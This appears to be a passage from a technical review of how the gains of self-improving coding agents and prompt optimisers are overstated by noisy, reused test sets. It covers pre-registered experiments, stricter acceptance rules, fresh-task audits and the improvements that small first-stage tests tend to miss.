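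The formula applies to the best-scoring candidate whether or not the search keeps it. Many searches keep a change only if it scores higher than the current version. This rule increases the bias when most changes are harmful. A change that truly lowers performance by one standard error passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured gain is on average 1.5 standard errors too high.

Repeating the selection many times also increases the overstatement. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) analyzes a loop that tests 99 proposals, none of which changes true performance. If the errors are independent, the loop accepts 4.2 of them on average and reports a gain of 2.5 standard errors.

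### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and statistical tests before the first of their 336 runs, which makes their results harder to attribute to selective analysis. They finished the analysis script ten minutes into the experiment, when 16 runs were complete.

In the main runs, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own instruction for one of three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each of 20 rounds, the model was shown four of its mistakes and wrote four new instructions. Under greedy acceptance, the simplest rule, the loop adopted the best of the four if it scored higher than the current instruction.

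The selection set had 16, 64 or 256 items, and the loop reused it in every round. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set gave the model no extra information for writing instructions. Another 600 held-out items measured the true gain. Each row of the table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points.

| Task and model | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 16 items | Final score above held-out accuracy, 256 items |
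|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set reduced the overstatement by about 15 points in three of the settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

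Part of each gap could exist because the evaluation set was easy or hard from the start. After subtracting the starting instruction's gap, the average gap late in the runs was 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The formula for equally good candidates, with 80 rewrites and a variance of 0.05 per item, gives 13.6, 6.8 and 3.4. The close match is partly luck, because the noise differed between tasks and the rewrites were far from equally good. In earlier runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round were improvements.

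A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, where it raised the true gain by 10.5 and 6.4 points. On GSM8K, it raised the true gain by only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 2.2. There may have been little improvement to find there, since no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

The fuller version of the formula, which allows for real differences and for the acceptance rule, predicted the average overstatement well in the first round. With 16 items, it predicted 9.0 points for newly accepted instructions, and the actual average was 9.1. It was less accurate in individual settings such as Banking77, where it predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

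In later rounds, accepted changes were overstated by an average of only 5.2 points, about half of what the formula gives for fresh items. Hu and Tang suggest this is because the current instruction already has a lucky score on the same items, so a new instruction has to beat an inflated score. They call this possible effect lock-in. It would protect the loop from some bad changes but could also make it reject good ones.

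In a follow-up with the newer model Qwen3.5-4B, Hu and Tang started the loop from an instruction that an earlier run had already improved. This setup is perhaps more relevant to agent searches that start from a well-designed scaffold. With 16 items, the loop's reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. These figures are averages over eight runs. They are weaker evidence than the pre-registered results because the researchers added four of the runs after seeing the results of the others.

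### Two established prompt optimisers

The same problem appears in tools for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites an instruction after examining its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran each tool five times per setting, with 16 or 256 validation items, and compared the gain on those items with the gain on 600 held-out items. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 1,000 evaluations.

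| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

The table concerns the validation scores that GEPA uses to choose a winner. GEPA's developers report their results on separate test sets, so the table is not evidence that their published gains are too high.

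The small set made GEPA's reported gains much less accurate but had little effect on the quality of the program it found. With 16 items, GEPA could make about ten times as many rewriting attempts for the same number of evaluations, which seems to have made up for the noisier choices. When Hu and Tang raised the budget to 2,250 evaluations, GEPA produced 91 programs with 16 items and nine with 256, and the true gains were still similar. MIPROv2 considered almost the same instructions with either set, so it did not get this benefit from the smaller one. On TREC, the larger set doubled MIPROv2's true gain but required 16 times as many evaluations.

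Writing extra candidates takes fairly little compute for coding agents on SWE-bench, so the GEPA result suggests using small tests during the search and a separate, larger test for the report. But Hu and Tang tested only instructions, on tasks with one short correct answer, and none of their experiments involved agents or code. Coding agents' results vary more from run to run, and Hu and Tang's formula predicts a larger winner's curse when this noise increases and the real differences between candidates stay the same.

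### Stricter rules for accepting a change

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence before adopting a change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and only tasks that exactly one of them solves count. The test starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half the current amount on the new version for each task that counts, so a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The search adopts the new version once the money reaches 20 units.

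If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, so the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds no matter when the search stops, so the search can end a clear comparison early.

PACE needs far more tasks to confirm a small improvement than a large one. If the new agent alone solves 33 of every 100 tasks and the old one alone solves 3, a 30-point improvement, the money reaches 20 after fewer than 30 tasks on average. If the figures are 10 and 5, a 5-point improvement, it takes about 500 tasks. If the new agent wins less than 63% of the tasks that only one agent solves, the money tends to shrink, and PACE will usually reject a real improvement however many tasks it uses. A smaller stake would reduce this problem but make large improvements slower to confirm.

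ZayxShawn tested PACE on prompts for small Qwen2.5 models, using 40 problems to select changes. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was a large improvement. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them did not help on fresh problems. PACE made only the one good change in every run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. When ZayxShawn made the instruction less harmful, so that removing it was worth 18 points, greedy acceptance gained all 18 and PACE gained 14.

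In a second experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run, 72 to 100% of which did not help, and the smallest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. PACE made almost no changes. A simpler paired test with a fixed number of problems did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit may come from requiring more evidence rather than from the betting method.

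Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs were less encouraging. They compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A significance test adopted the best new instruction only if it beat the old one at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picked the best instruction on half of the selection set and adopted it only if it also won on the other half.
- A calibrated rule shrank each measured gain, using earlier runs to estimate how large real gains tend to be.

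With 16 items, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on held-out items (standard error 1.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). The significance test accepted three changes in 32 runs, compared with 69 for greedy acceptance, and missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of gain on the two TREC settings.

The rules helped with isolated decisions on fresh items, where the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the calibrated rule raised it by 0.28. The advantage disappeared over whole runs, where the loop reused its items. Lock-in could explain this, because a lucky current score is harder to beat, which already makes greedy acceptance stricter than it looks.

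The pre-registered comparison did not include PACE. In smaller exploratory runs on TREC, a version of PACE with adjustable stakes made no changes with 16 items. With 64 items it gained 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance. ZayxShawn's experiments favour strict rules partly because the one real improvement was large enough to pass any reasonable test. When progress comes in several modest steps, a strict rule can miss most of it.

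The 5% limit also applies to one candidate at a time, so a search that tests 80 useless candidates could still adopt up to four of them on average. The limit no longer holds if the search picks the best of several candidates before testing, or reuses the same tasks round after round. Strict acceptance could also harm the DGM, because all of these rules would have rejected the two lower-scoring agents in its best lineage.

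### Fresh tasks for the final report

A simpler remedy is to leave the search unchanged and measure its result on tasks it has never used. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 such items and scored only the starting instruction and the one in use after 19 rounds. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 selection items had already used.

The loops' reported gains were 10.8 points too high on average, and the audit removed this bias. It also reduced the typical error in a single run's reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a 64-item audit often cannot show whether a given run improved anything. With 128 items, the typical error was still 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring a gain of a few points takes a few hundred items.

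Shrinking the measured gains requires no extra evaluations, but it worked less well. It removed most of the bias on average, though the remaining bias in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The shrinkage factor corrects for luck that differs between candidates but not for luck they share, which builds up when the loop reuses the same items.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate method, SIREN, which starts after the search has produced a shortlist, whereas PACE works during the search. SIREN randomly splits a separate pool of tasks into two halves, using one to set each candidate's weight and the other to score the candidates. It averages the results over ten splits and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both steps.

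The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with 11 models and two methods of tuning prompts. Reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it gave results 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value on average. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

This comparison makes the winner's curse look larger than it was, because the reference is the expected score under SIREN's own weights. At the settings used, a prompt that scores 30% gets only about 5% more weight than one that scores 25%. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's average score, and a good prompt should beat it even without luck. Another method in the same experiments gives a better comparison. It picked one winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half. Averaged over ten splits, its results were 0.7 to 0.9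 points below the same-data scores, which puts the winner's curse at under a point in these experiments.

SIREN makes sense for judging a tuning method whose shortlist is cheap to test. Once someone has chosen a coding agent, an audit of only that agent and the starting agent is more useful and costs less. At the DGM's average price, testing a shortlist of five agents on 60 fresh SWE-bench tasks would cost about $1,750, while the audit would cost about $700.

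### How much of the DGM's gain was real?

On Polyglot, the DGM's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On all 225 tasks, the starting agent scored 14.2% and the winner 30.7%. The gain was 24.0 points on the selection tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark.

The full benchmark includes the 50 selection tasks, so the gain on the other 175 may be smaller still. The starting agent solved 7 of the 50 and 32 of the 225, while the winner solved 19 and 69. If both agents' results on the 50 tasks were the same in the full test, they solved 25 and 50 of the other 175, a rise of 14.3 points from 14.3% to 28.6%. If the winner reran the 50 tasks for the full test, it was probably less lucky and solved fewer than 19 of them, which would put its score on the rest above 28.6%. A reasonable estimate of the gain on unseen tasks is 14 to 17 points, or 60 to 70% of the reported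 24 points.

The starting agent scored almost the same on both sets, so the 50 tasks were not unusually easy for it. The shortfall probably comes from selecting an agent that scored well by chance, from changes that suited the failed tasks they were based on, or from both.

On SWE-bench, the overstatement is probably a much smaller share of the gain. The winner's 50.0% comes from 200 tasks, including the 60 used to select it for the larger test. Averaging in the other 140 reduces a 10-point overestimate on those 60 to about 3 points. Picking the best of the few agents with 200-task scores could add another 2 or 3 points to the overstatement.

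A null calculation like the one in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives a similar answer. If all 41 working children had been exactly as good as the starting agent, at 20%, the standard error on 60 tasks would be 5.2 points, and the best of the 42 agents would appear to have gained about 11 points by chance. This figure would be smaller if the agents tended to succeed on the same tasks. The DGM's 30-point gain is far larger, so most of it must be real.

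Zhang and colleagues address concerns about overfitting by testing agents on benchmarks that the search never used. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent developed on Polyglot itself. This is strong evidence of a real improvement, because nobody had chosen the SWE-bench agent for its Polyglot score. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the Polyglot agent raising the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

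Other transfer tests support the same conclusion. The SWE-bench agent raised o3-mini's score on 200 SWE-bench tasks from 23.0% to 33.0%, although its search had not used that model. The winning agent from a separate Polyglot search restricted to Python tasks did about as well in other languages as one from a search that used all the languages.

The repeated runs are less useful as a reply. Three Polyglot searches averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is exactly what scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on the 50 selection tasks would give. If the figures do come from those tasks, they are evidence that the search reliably reaches about 40% there, but they don't help to estimate the overstatement, because each winner's score would have the same upward bias.

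The search left 300 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks unused. Testing the starting agent and the winner on those 300 would have checked the gain directly and cost about $3,500 at the average price, or 16% of the search budget. If the gain was close to 30 points, the standard error would have been about 3 points.

### Gains that appear when nothing has changed

An audit on fresh tasks corrects the total score, but researchers often also count the tasks an agent has newly solved and those it has started to fail, and noise can create both. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem and the temperature at zero. In the second test, the model appeared to have learned to solve six problems and forgotten how to solve nine.

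Most of these changes came from the server handling many requests at once. In another comparison, the model's verdict changed on 16 of the 200 problems when the server handled 64 requests together, and on four when it handled them one at a time.

Sampling more answers per problem did not by itself prevent false gains. A common method counts a problem as newly within reach if the old model never solved it in 128 attempts and the new one solves it at least once. When the unchanged model was compared with itself, this rule counted 7 of the 25 competition problems it had not solved the first time as gains. Requiring two successes would have excluded all seven, since each was solved only once. Across 110 such comparisons, however, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems not solved the first time.

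Xu and colleagues, who were studying changes to a model's weights, controlled for this by putting an untrained copy through the same tests as the trained models. Some differences remained. Three forms of self-training improved at most two of 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, while training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11.

An agent search could use the same control by entering unchanged copies of the starting agent as if they were new candidates. The best copy's apparent gain would directly measure the winner's curse, without assumptions about the noise. Running five copies on 60 SWE-bench tasks each would cost about $1,750 at the DGM's average price. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* suggests the more complete control of running the whole loop with shuffled feedback or with proposals that cannot help.

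Neither control would show how much the result depends on a single run of the search. Ye, Li and colleagues examined this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), using web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and use them on later ones. They tested two such methods with GPT-5 mini on three benchmarks and ran each experiment three times. Adding the notes increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons. On one group of 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points without notes and by 7.8 with one of the methods. An agent that is unlucky early on writes different notes, which affect its later tasks.

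The order of the tasks also mattered. On WebArena, the better method raised the average score by 1.5 points when the tasks came in their usual order, which runs roughly from easy to hard, but that gain could easily be chance (p = 0.23). When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the score by 4.5 points. Some of the notes recommended actions that were impossible in a browser, and clearer information about the tasks and the environment recovered 31% of the loss.

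These agents changed their notes rather than their code, but a code-rewriting search also builds on its own earlier results, so early luck could have lasting effects there too. Measuring those effects requires repeating the whole search. The DGM's 50.0% on SWE-bench comes from a single run, and two more would cost about $44,000.

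## Which improvements do cheap first stages miss?

Testing on few tasks can make a search pass over good candidates, as well as inflate the winners' scores. Small tests favour gains that are large, quick to appear and present on the sampled tasks. They are much more likely to miss a gain that is modest, confined to certain kinds of task or slow to develop. A search that uses small tests in its first stages may therefore move away from such gains, even when they are worth having.

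### How many tasks it takes to detect a gain

Suppose someone wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, using a test that would accept a useless change only 5% of the time. If parent and child attempt the same tasks, the number of tasks needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × v / d²

d is the true gain, and v is the per-task variance of the difference between the two agents' results. The constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

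A v of 0.1 means that parent and child get different results on about one task in ten. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes about 250 tasks, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 1,500, three times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains. Large gains have a higher variance, since a 20-point gain has to change the result on at least 20 tasks in every 100, but detecting them still takes far fewer tasks.

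| True gain | Newly solved, per 100 tasks | Newly failed, per 100 tasks | Tasks needed | Chance of detection with 60 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6 | 4 | 1,500 | 12% |
| 5 points | 7.6 | 2.6 | 250 | 34% |
| 10 points | 12 | 2 | 80 | 69% |
| 20 points | 22 | 2 | 30 | 97% |

If gains add up, ten changes that each add 2 points improve the score as much as one change that adds 20. A 60-task test would almost always detect the 20-point change, but on average it would detect only about one of the ten smaller ones.

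The table understates how many tasks are needed to compare coding agents. At the median run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, two runs of an unchanged agent have a v of about 0.22, which more than doubles that number. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take about 3,500 task runs per agent, or seven passes over SWE-bench Verified. (Their figure of nine passes fits the same formula with a two-sided test, which also tests for losses.) Wang found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so repeated passes help.

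*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses an unusually high 52 runs per pairing on a single coding task, and scores them on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail. This scoring can reveal smaller differences, but results from one task don't show whether a change helps on others.

The DGM keeps every working child and gives higher scorers a better chance of becoming parents, without testing whether score differences are significant. It doesn't formally reject small gains, but noise in the scores obscures them. On 60 shared tasks with a v of 0.1, a child that is truly 2 points better than its parent scores lower about 31% of the time, counting half of any ties, and a child that is truly 2 points worse scores higher just as often. Small improvements and small mistakes can therefore accumulate in the archive together.

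### The gains from single patches

Weng and colleagues list the patches (code changes) behind their three best SWE-bench agents, with the gain from each. The table covers the best agent. The last column is a calculation for a 50-task test, using the same assumptions as before.

| Patch | Reported gain | Chance of detection with 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Updated test logic | 22 points | 96% |
| Docutils debugging, core agent logic, snippet tool | 10 points each | 62% |
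| Edit tools, version 2 | 5 points | 30% |
| Edit tools, version 3 | 2 points | 12% |
| Edit tools, version 1 | 1 point | 8% |

A 50-task test can reliably detect only the largest of these gains. It would detect a 10-point gain somewhat more often than not. The first version of the edit tools would pass only slightly more often than a useless change, which would pass 5% of the time.

The reported gains are only a rough guide. They add up to 60 points, but the agent's score rose by 51, from 20.0% to 71.0%. Weng and colleagues don't say which tasks each gain comes from, and a 1-point gain is too small to come from a single set of 50 or 60 tasks, so some of the scores must come from a larger set or from two different sets. The search also switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Sonnet 4.5 for its last ten rounds, which could account for part of a gain credited to a patch. The list covers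 only patches that ended up in a top agent, so it doesn't show how many good ones the search lost.

The average gain per step was also smaller on SWE-bench, the more expensive benchmark. Weng and colleagues report that their search reached its best Polyglot score in four steps and its best SWE-bench score in eight. Scores rose about 50 points in total on each benchmark, so the average step was roughly 12 points on Polyglot and 6 on SWE-bench. Detecting a typical step would take about 60 tasks on Polyglot but more than 150 on SWE-bench, where each task also costs about six times as much with the same model.

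### Gains outside the sampled tasks

Some changes help a lot, but only on a few tasks. Suppose a new tool raises the solve rate by 50 percentage points on bugs that span several files, and such bugs make up a tenth of the benchmark. The tool raises the overall solve rate by 5 points, but a first stage of 10 random tasks has a 35% chance of including no such bugs.

A search that tests mainly on tasks that separate its early candidates, like EvalAlloc, is especially likely to miss gains on hard tasks. A cascade from easy to hard cases, like AlphaEvolve's, might also miss them, because it could reject a program for failing a few easy cases before testing it on the hard ones it would solve.

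A larger random sample would reveal most of these gains, but more testing on the same few projects cannot reveal a gain that exists only in others. The DGM's SWE-bench tasks come from three projects, and the nine missing projects supply about two fifths of the full benchmark. A change that added 10 points in those nine projects and nothing elsewhere would raise the full benchmark score by about 4 points but would not raise the score on any of the DGM's task sets.

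The opposite error is to overvalue a change because it suits the sample. One of the 10-point patches in Weng and colleagues' best agent is called "docutils_debug". Docutils is a text-processing library that Sphinx depends on, and Sphinx supplies half the tasks in their 50-task set but less than a tenth of the full benchmark. If the patch helps only with Sphinx, and its 10 points were measured on the small set, it would add less than 2 points on the full benchmark. Its focus on Sphinx is a guess from its name, but testing the agent with and without the patch on other projects would show whether it helps there too.

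Changes that help in only one project may be fairly rare, since the DGM prompts for general improvements and its best SWE-bench agent also did well on Polyglot. But the search may still have missed good changes that didn't help with Django or Sphinx.

### Time limits

A time limit also filters out agents, because tasks they would have solved with more time count as failures. Wang and colleagues raised the limit from one hour to five hours for the longer HGM search to reduce the risk of eliminating stronger agents too early.

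Many plausible improvements make an agent run longer. One of the patches that led to the DGM's best SWE-bench agent makes the agent try again, up to three attempts in total, if its fix is empty or changes only test files. If each attempt took 25 minutes, a one-hour limit would cut off the third, and the patch would look less useful than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that the DGM's stronger agents cost more to run than the starting agent, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. If running time rises with cost, a fixed time limit will affect more agents as a search progresses.

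The five-hour limit applied to self-modification as well as to benchmark tasks. A short limit on rewriting favours small edits because a parent may run out of time before finishing a large one.

Nobody has measured how much the longer limit helped. Wang and colleagues also changed the starting agent, the task set and the budget for that search, and they don't report how many agents had run out of time under the old limit. A time limit can also be deliberate, because users may prefer an agent that solves slightly fewer tasks much faster. But a sharp cut-off reflects that preference crudely, since it gives full credit for a fix after 59 minutes and none after 61. HGM's parallel testing adds a separate bias toward quick results, because easy successes arrive before slow failures.

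### Changes that pay off later

A change can also be valuable mainly because later changes build on it. In Weng and colleagues' best agent, the first version of the edit tools added 1 point, and the next two versions added 5 and 2. In their third-best agent, the first version of the multi-file tools added 1 point and the second added 7. A search that required clear evidence for each change would probably have rejected both first versions. These differences are small enough to be noise, but the pattern is plausible because a tool often needs a second round of work before it is useful.

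Some changes improve an agent's ability to rewrite itself without making it better at benchmark tasks. One HGM agent modified itself to carry out several self-modifications in response to a single request. That could greatly benefit its descendants without raising its own score.

This may partly explain why an agent's own score correlates only weakly with the best score among its descendants. But noise would weaken the correlation even if an agent's true ability predicted its descendants' success perfectly, so the weak correlation doesn't show how common delayed gains are.

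The DGM offers some protection because every agent in the archive can still become a parent. In its best SWE-bench lineage, the agents from rounds 4 and 56 scored below their parents, but a later agent in the lineage outperformed all its predecessors.

The two agents may not have been worse than their parents, since equally good agents can easily score several points apart on 60 tasks. In that case, their lower scores reflect bad luck rather than real setbacks that later led to improvements. Keeping them was right either way, but two drops in score in one successful lineage can't show how often low scorers turn out to be useful.

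The protection is strong for small drops in score but weakens as the drop grows. Under the DGM's formula, a child that scores 40% when its parent scored 45% has 71% of the weight it would have with the parent's score and the same number of children. If the child scores 20%, that share falls to an eighth.

Keeping low-scoring agents also does little for improvements that help only on tasks outside the sample. If a change helps only with bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library that is not in the DGM's task sets, the agent's descendants will inherit the benefit but score no higher for it, so the search could keep the change only by accident.

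The final agent can also lack a useful change because the search found it in a different branch. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove improvements in their experiments. Their best agent had eight of them, while the best agent from their version of the DGM had five. That DGM search had discovered the other four, but in separate branches, and a DGM agent can inherit tools only from its own ancestors. It is unclear whether low scores on small tests caused those branches to stop producing descendants.

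### Two analogues from training neural networks

Researchers in other fields have measured the harm of judging too early more directly. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to a neural network during training. They chose schedules based on results after a short stretch of training, then used them for much longer.

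They explain the problem with a simplified model in which the expected loss, a measure of error, is

L = ½ Σ hᵢ ( E[θᵢ]² + V[θᵢ] + σᵢ² )

Each i is a direction in which the network can change, and hᵢ is how steeply the loss rises in that direction. E[θᵢ] is the average distance from the best value, V[θᵢ] is the random fluctuation around that average, and σᵢ² is noise that no schedule can remove. Cutting the learning rate reduces the fluctuation at once, which helps most in the steep directions. It also slows progress in the shallow directions, but that slowdown matters only later.

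In a test with 1,000 directions, a schedule that minimised the loss one step at a time reached a loss of 63.9 after 250 steps, while a schedule optimised for all 250 steps reached 4.3. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the schedule that had been best for 100 steps had a training loss after 20,000 steps more than 1,000 times as high as the schedule chosen for the full length. The difference in classification errors was smaller.

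For agents, the equivalent of a short horizon is to judge a rewrite by its own score and ignore what its descendants achieve.

In *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) looked for good ways to alter training images, such as cropping or recolouring. They scored each candidate program after one epoch (one pass through the training data), then retrained the best candidates from each search method for 20 epochs and compared the two rankings.

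| Image set and network | Candidates retrained | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet | 41 | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 43 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 42 | 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 43 | −0.02 | −0.32 to 0.28 |

The one-epoch score was a good guide in one setting and nearly useless in two others. Altering training images makes early learning harder but can help the network in the long run, so a one-epoch test can wrongly reject a method that does this. TrivialAugment, a standard method of this kind, scored 46.7% on CIFAR-10 after one epoch, compared with 58.3% for unaltered images. After 20 epochs it was ahead, 80.4% to 76.6%. The order also reversed on the other two image sets.

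The retrained candidates had done well in the first round, and a narrow range of scores can hide a correlation. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues compared one-epoch scores from two networks on CIFAR-10. Within the same range of scores, the correlation was still 0.82, so the narrow range probably isn't the whole explanation. But they trained each candidate only once, and the check covered thousands of candidates spread more evenly over that range.

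This comparison is most relevant to time limits, because one epoch of training ends before the slower methods catch up. Neither study is a good guide to the effect of using fewer tasks, since a small random sample makes a score noisy but not systematically wrong. The researchers could not tell from the one-epoch scores alone which settings they were reliable in, and found out only by training for longer.

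### Large gains first

On a small budget, it may be right to look for large gains first. If the variance stays the same, the number of tasks needed to confirm a gain falls with the square of its size, so the points gained per task run rise with the cube. Allowing for the higher variance of large gains, a 20-point gain still yields about 500 times as many points per task run as a 2-point gain. Confirming one 2-point gain would take about 3,000 task runs for parent and child together, and the DGM's whole budget covered fewer than 4,000.

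Weng and colleagues' list is consistent with this order. If the list runs from the earliest patch to the latest, their best agent gained 52 points from its first four patches and 8 from its last three. A 60-task test is large enough early in such a search but too small once only modest gains remain, so it would make sense to enlarge the test as the search goes on.

The main risk is that an early gain makes later ones harder to reach. In Wu and colleagues' simplified model, taking the best immediate step is also the best long-term plan if there is no noise, or if every direction is equally steep and equally noisy, but it does badly when the directions differ and the measurements are noisy. Agent searches are certainly noisy. It is unknown whether early gains in a scaffold block later ones, though the DGM did worse on both benchmarks when it always modified its top scorer.

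Testing small changes together would take fewer tasks than testing each one separately. Ten compatible changes worth 2 points each add up to a 20-point gain, which about 30 tasks can detect. ELITE already combines several improvements into one agent, although it uses a language model's judgement to choose them. But a combined score can hide harmful changes, since five changes worth +2 points would cancel out five worth −2.

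### Retesting the rejected candidates

The evidence from searches over coding agents is indirect. Researchers have measured how poorly an agent's score predicts its best descendant's score, and recorded the DGM's two dips and the gains from Weng and colleagues' patches. The claim that small tests and short time limits cause these searches to lose good changes and end with worse agents is only an inference from the arithmetic and from other fields.

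The closest direct evidence comes from Luo and colleagues, who replayed searches over question-answering scaffolds. The ten candidates that ranked highest on the small test were less than half a point worse than the true top ten, which suggests the loss can be small. But the replay doesn't show which kinds of improvement the small test missed, and it couldn't include descendants that the search never created.

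A direct test would be to retest the candidates that a finished search passed over. At least 33 of the DGM's 41 working children were never evaluated on more than 60 tasks. Someone could run all 41 and the starting agent on the other 440 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The comparison should exclude the original 60 tasks because children that scored low on them were probably unlucky, so including those results would understate their ability.

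This retest would cost about $108,000 at the DGM's average price. A new search with a cheap model would be more practical. Ren and colleagues paid about 4 to 6 cents per task run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on SWE-bench Pro, so a retest of the same size would cost roughly $1,000 at those prices.

The retest would show how many children were truly better than their parents and what share of those the search missed. It should group these children by the size of their gain, the projects in which they improved and how often they ran out of time. If the search mostly missed small gains spread across all kinds of tasks, larger tests would help. If the missed gains were mostly in projects outside the 60 tasks, the search would need different tasks. Children that often ran out of time would need another run with a longer limit.

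At the median noise for coding agents, each comparison between a parent and child on 440 tasks would still have a standard error of about 2 points. The experiment could therefore estimate averages for groups of children, but identifying a 2-point gain in a single child would require repeated runs.

Retesting would also miss changes that help only in later generations. To find those, the researchers could have ten low-scoring and ten high-scoring agents write five children each, then compare each parent's best child on fresh tasks. A search can also check rejected agents while it runs, as EvoAlloc does.
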